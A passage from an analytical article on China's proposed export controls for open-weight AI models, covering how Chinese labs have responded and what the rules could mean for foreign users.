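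If Z.ai published GLM-5.5 before the catalogue took effect, it would have to register but would not need the new licence. In ChinaTalk's view, this gives labs a reason to release their largest models quickly. Z.ai may not be able to, because the American rule on rented chips could delay GLM-5.5.

### What the labs have done

Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered with MOFCOM and completed both open-source releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement. Neither was on ChinaTalk's October list of companies with models above two trillion parameters, so they may have registered because of a high ranking or as a precaution. In early November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is better evidence than the Yuyuan Tantian report that the proposal has not stopped large releases, because it does not depend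 on an official account.

Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson linked these decisions to the proposed export ban. The draft gives labs a strong reason to do this, because the automatic licence is available for restricted technologies but not for prohibited ones. A model that wrote malicious code too well might therefore be impossible to export. The labs may also have been concerned about misuse. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models would become good enough at hacking to do real harm.

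Z.ai took a different approach in August. It trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, then delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. During the delay, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. This was two months before Announcement 48, but officials were already consulting companies about the draft. If the government had already told labs to weaken their models, Z.ai was not following that instruction.

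Alibaba may have had commercial reasons for withholding the weights of Qwen4-Max, although the decision looks like the clearest sign of a retreat from openness. Qwen3.8-Max was the only earlier Max model with downloadable weights, so Alibaba was returning to its usual practice. The company also sells cloud services, and a closed flagship model brings customers to them.

### Closing the models or holding a lever

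Some analysts think Beijing has begun to close its best models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) called the proposal China's latest move to limit transfers of tools it considers vital to national security and to its competition with Washington. Charles Li of the cybersecurity firm TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards its models' hacking abilities as strategic assets. The top-ten test supports this view because it would always cover China's best models, however small or efficient they became.

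In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reads the proposal as a warning that Beijing can shut off the supply of models, not a move to do so. Beijing has used the same catalogue this way before. In August 2020, while President Trump was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministries added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in any sale. ChinaTalk describes recent additions, such as methods for processing rare earths, as a way to turn China's dominance in production into leverage.

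Beijing says the revision is routine and is not aimed at any country. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) accuses foreign media of dwelling on the controls and ignoring how much remains unrestricted. Yuyuan Tantian contrasts the Chinese approach with American policies that sort countries into camps. The contrast is weaker than Yuyuan Tantian suggests, because MOFCOM also promises easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025.

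The evidence up to early December fits a policy of controlling the release of model weights better than one of ending it. Labs have kept releasing large models, and the draft treats publication more leniently than private deals. But MOFCOM could make the automatic licence slow or selective without rewriting the list, so labs' freedom to publish would depend on the government's continued goodwill. The promised weights of GLM-5.4 and MiniMax's M4 will be an early test. A short delay would prove little, since both companies say they are still doing safety work, but if neither set had appeared by mid-2027, the case that Beijing is ending open releases would be much stronger.

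### What foreign users could lose

If Beijing stopped the release of weights for China's best models, the European insurer would have to keep using its downloaded copy, switch to another developer or use the Chinese lab's API, which the draft does not restrict. Using the API would bring back the risks of a hosted service. Such a restriction could therefore expose foreign users to more Chinese influence, even though the rules are meant to keep technology in China.

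Foreign cloud companies might notice a change sooner. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said the paperwork could delay or prevent Chinese labs' partnerships with global cloud providers. He also thought it unclear what MOFCOM's promise of immediate clearance would mean in practice. A delay would hurt a host that needs the weights on launch day more than one that can wait for a public download.

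If Beijing wants the rules only as leverage, users might see no difference for years, until a dispute with Beijing held up a release they were counting on. A company that needs every new version, as a maker of coding tools might, would be the most exposed. It could reduce the risk by storing the weights it uses and testing a replacement from another country in advance. For American companies, their own government might restrict the models first.

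The controls are less of a concern for users of small models such as Qwen4-35B-A3B, which have far fewer than two trillion parameters. But a small model could also come under the controls if it became one of the ten most used in the world, so its popularity abroad could give Beijing a reason to control its successor.
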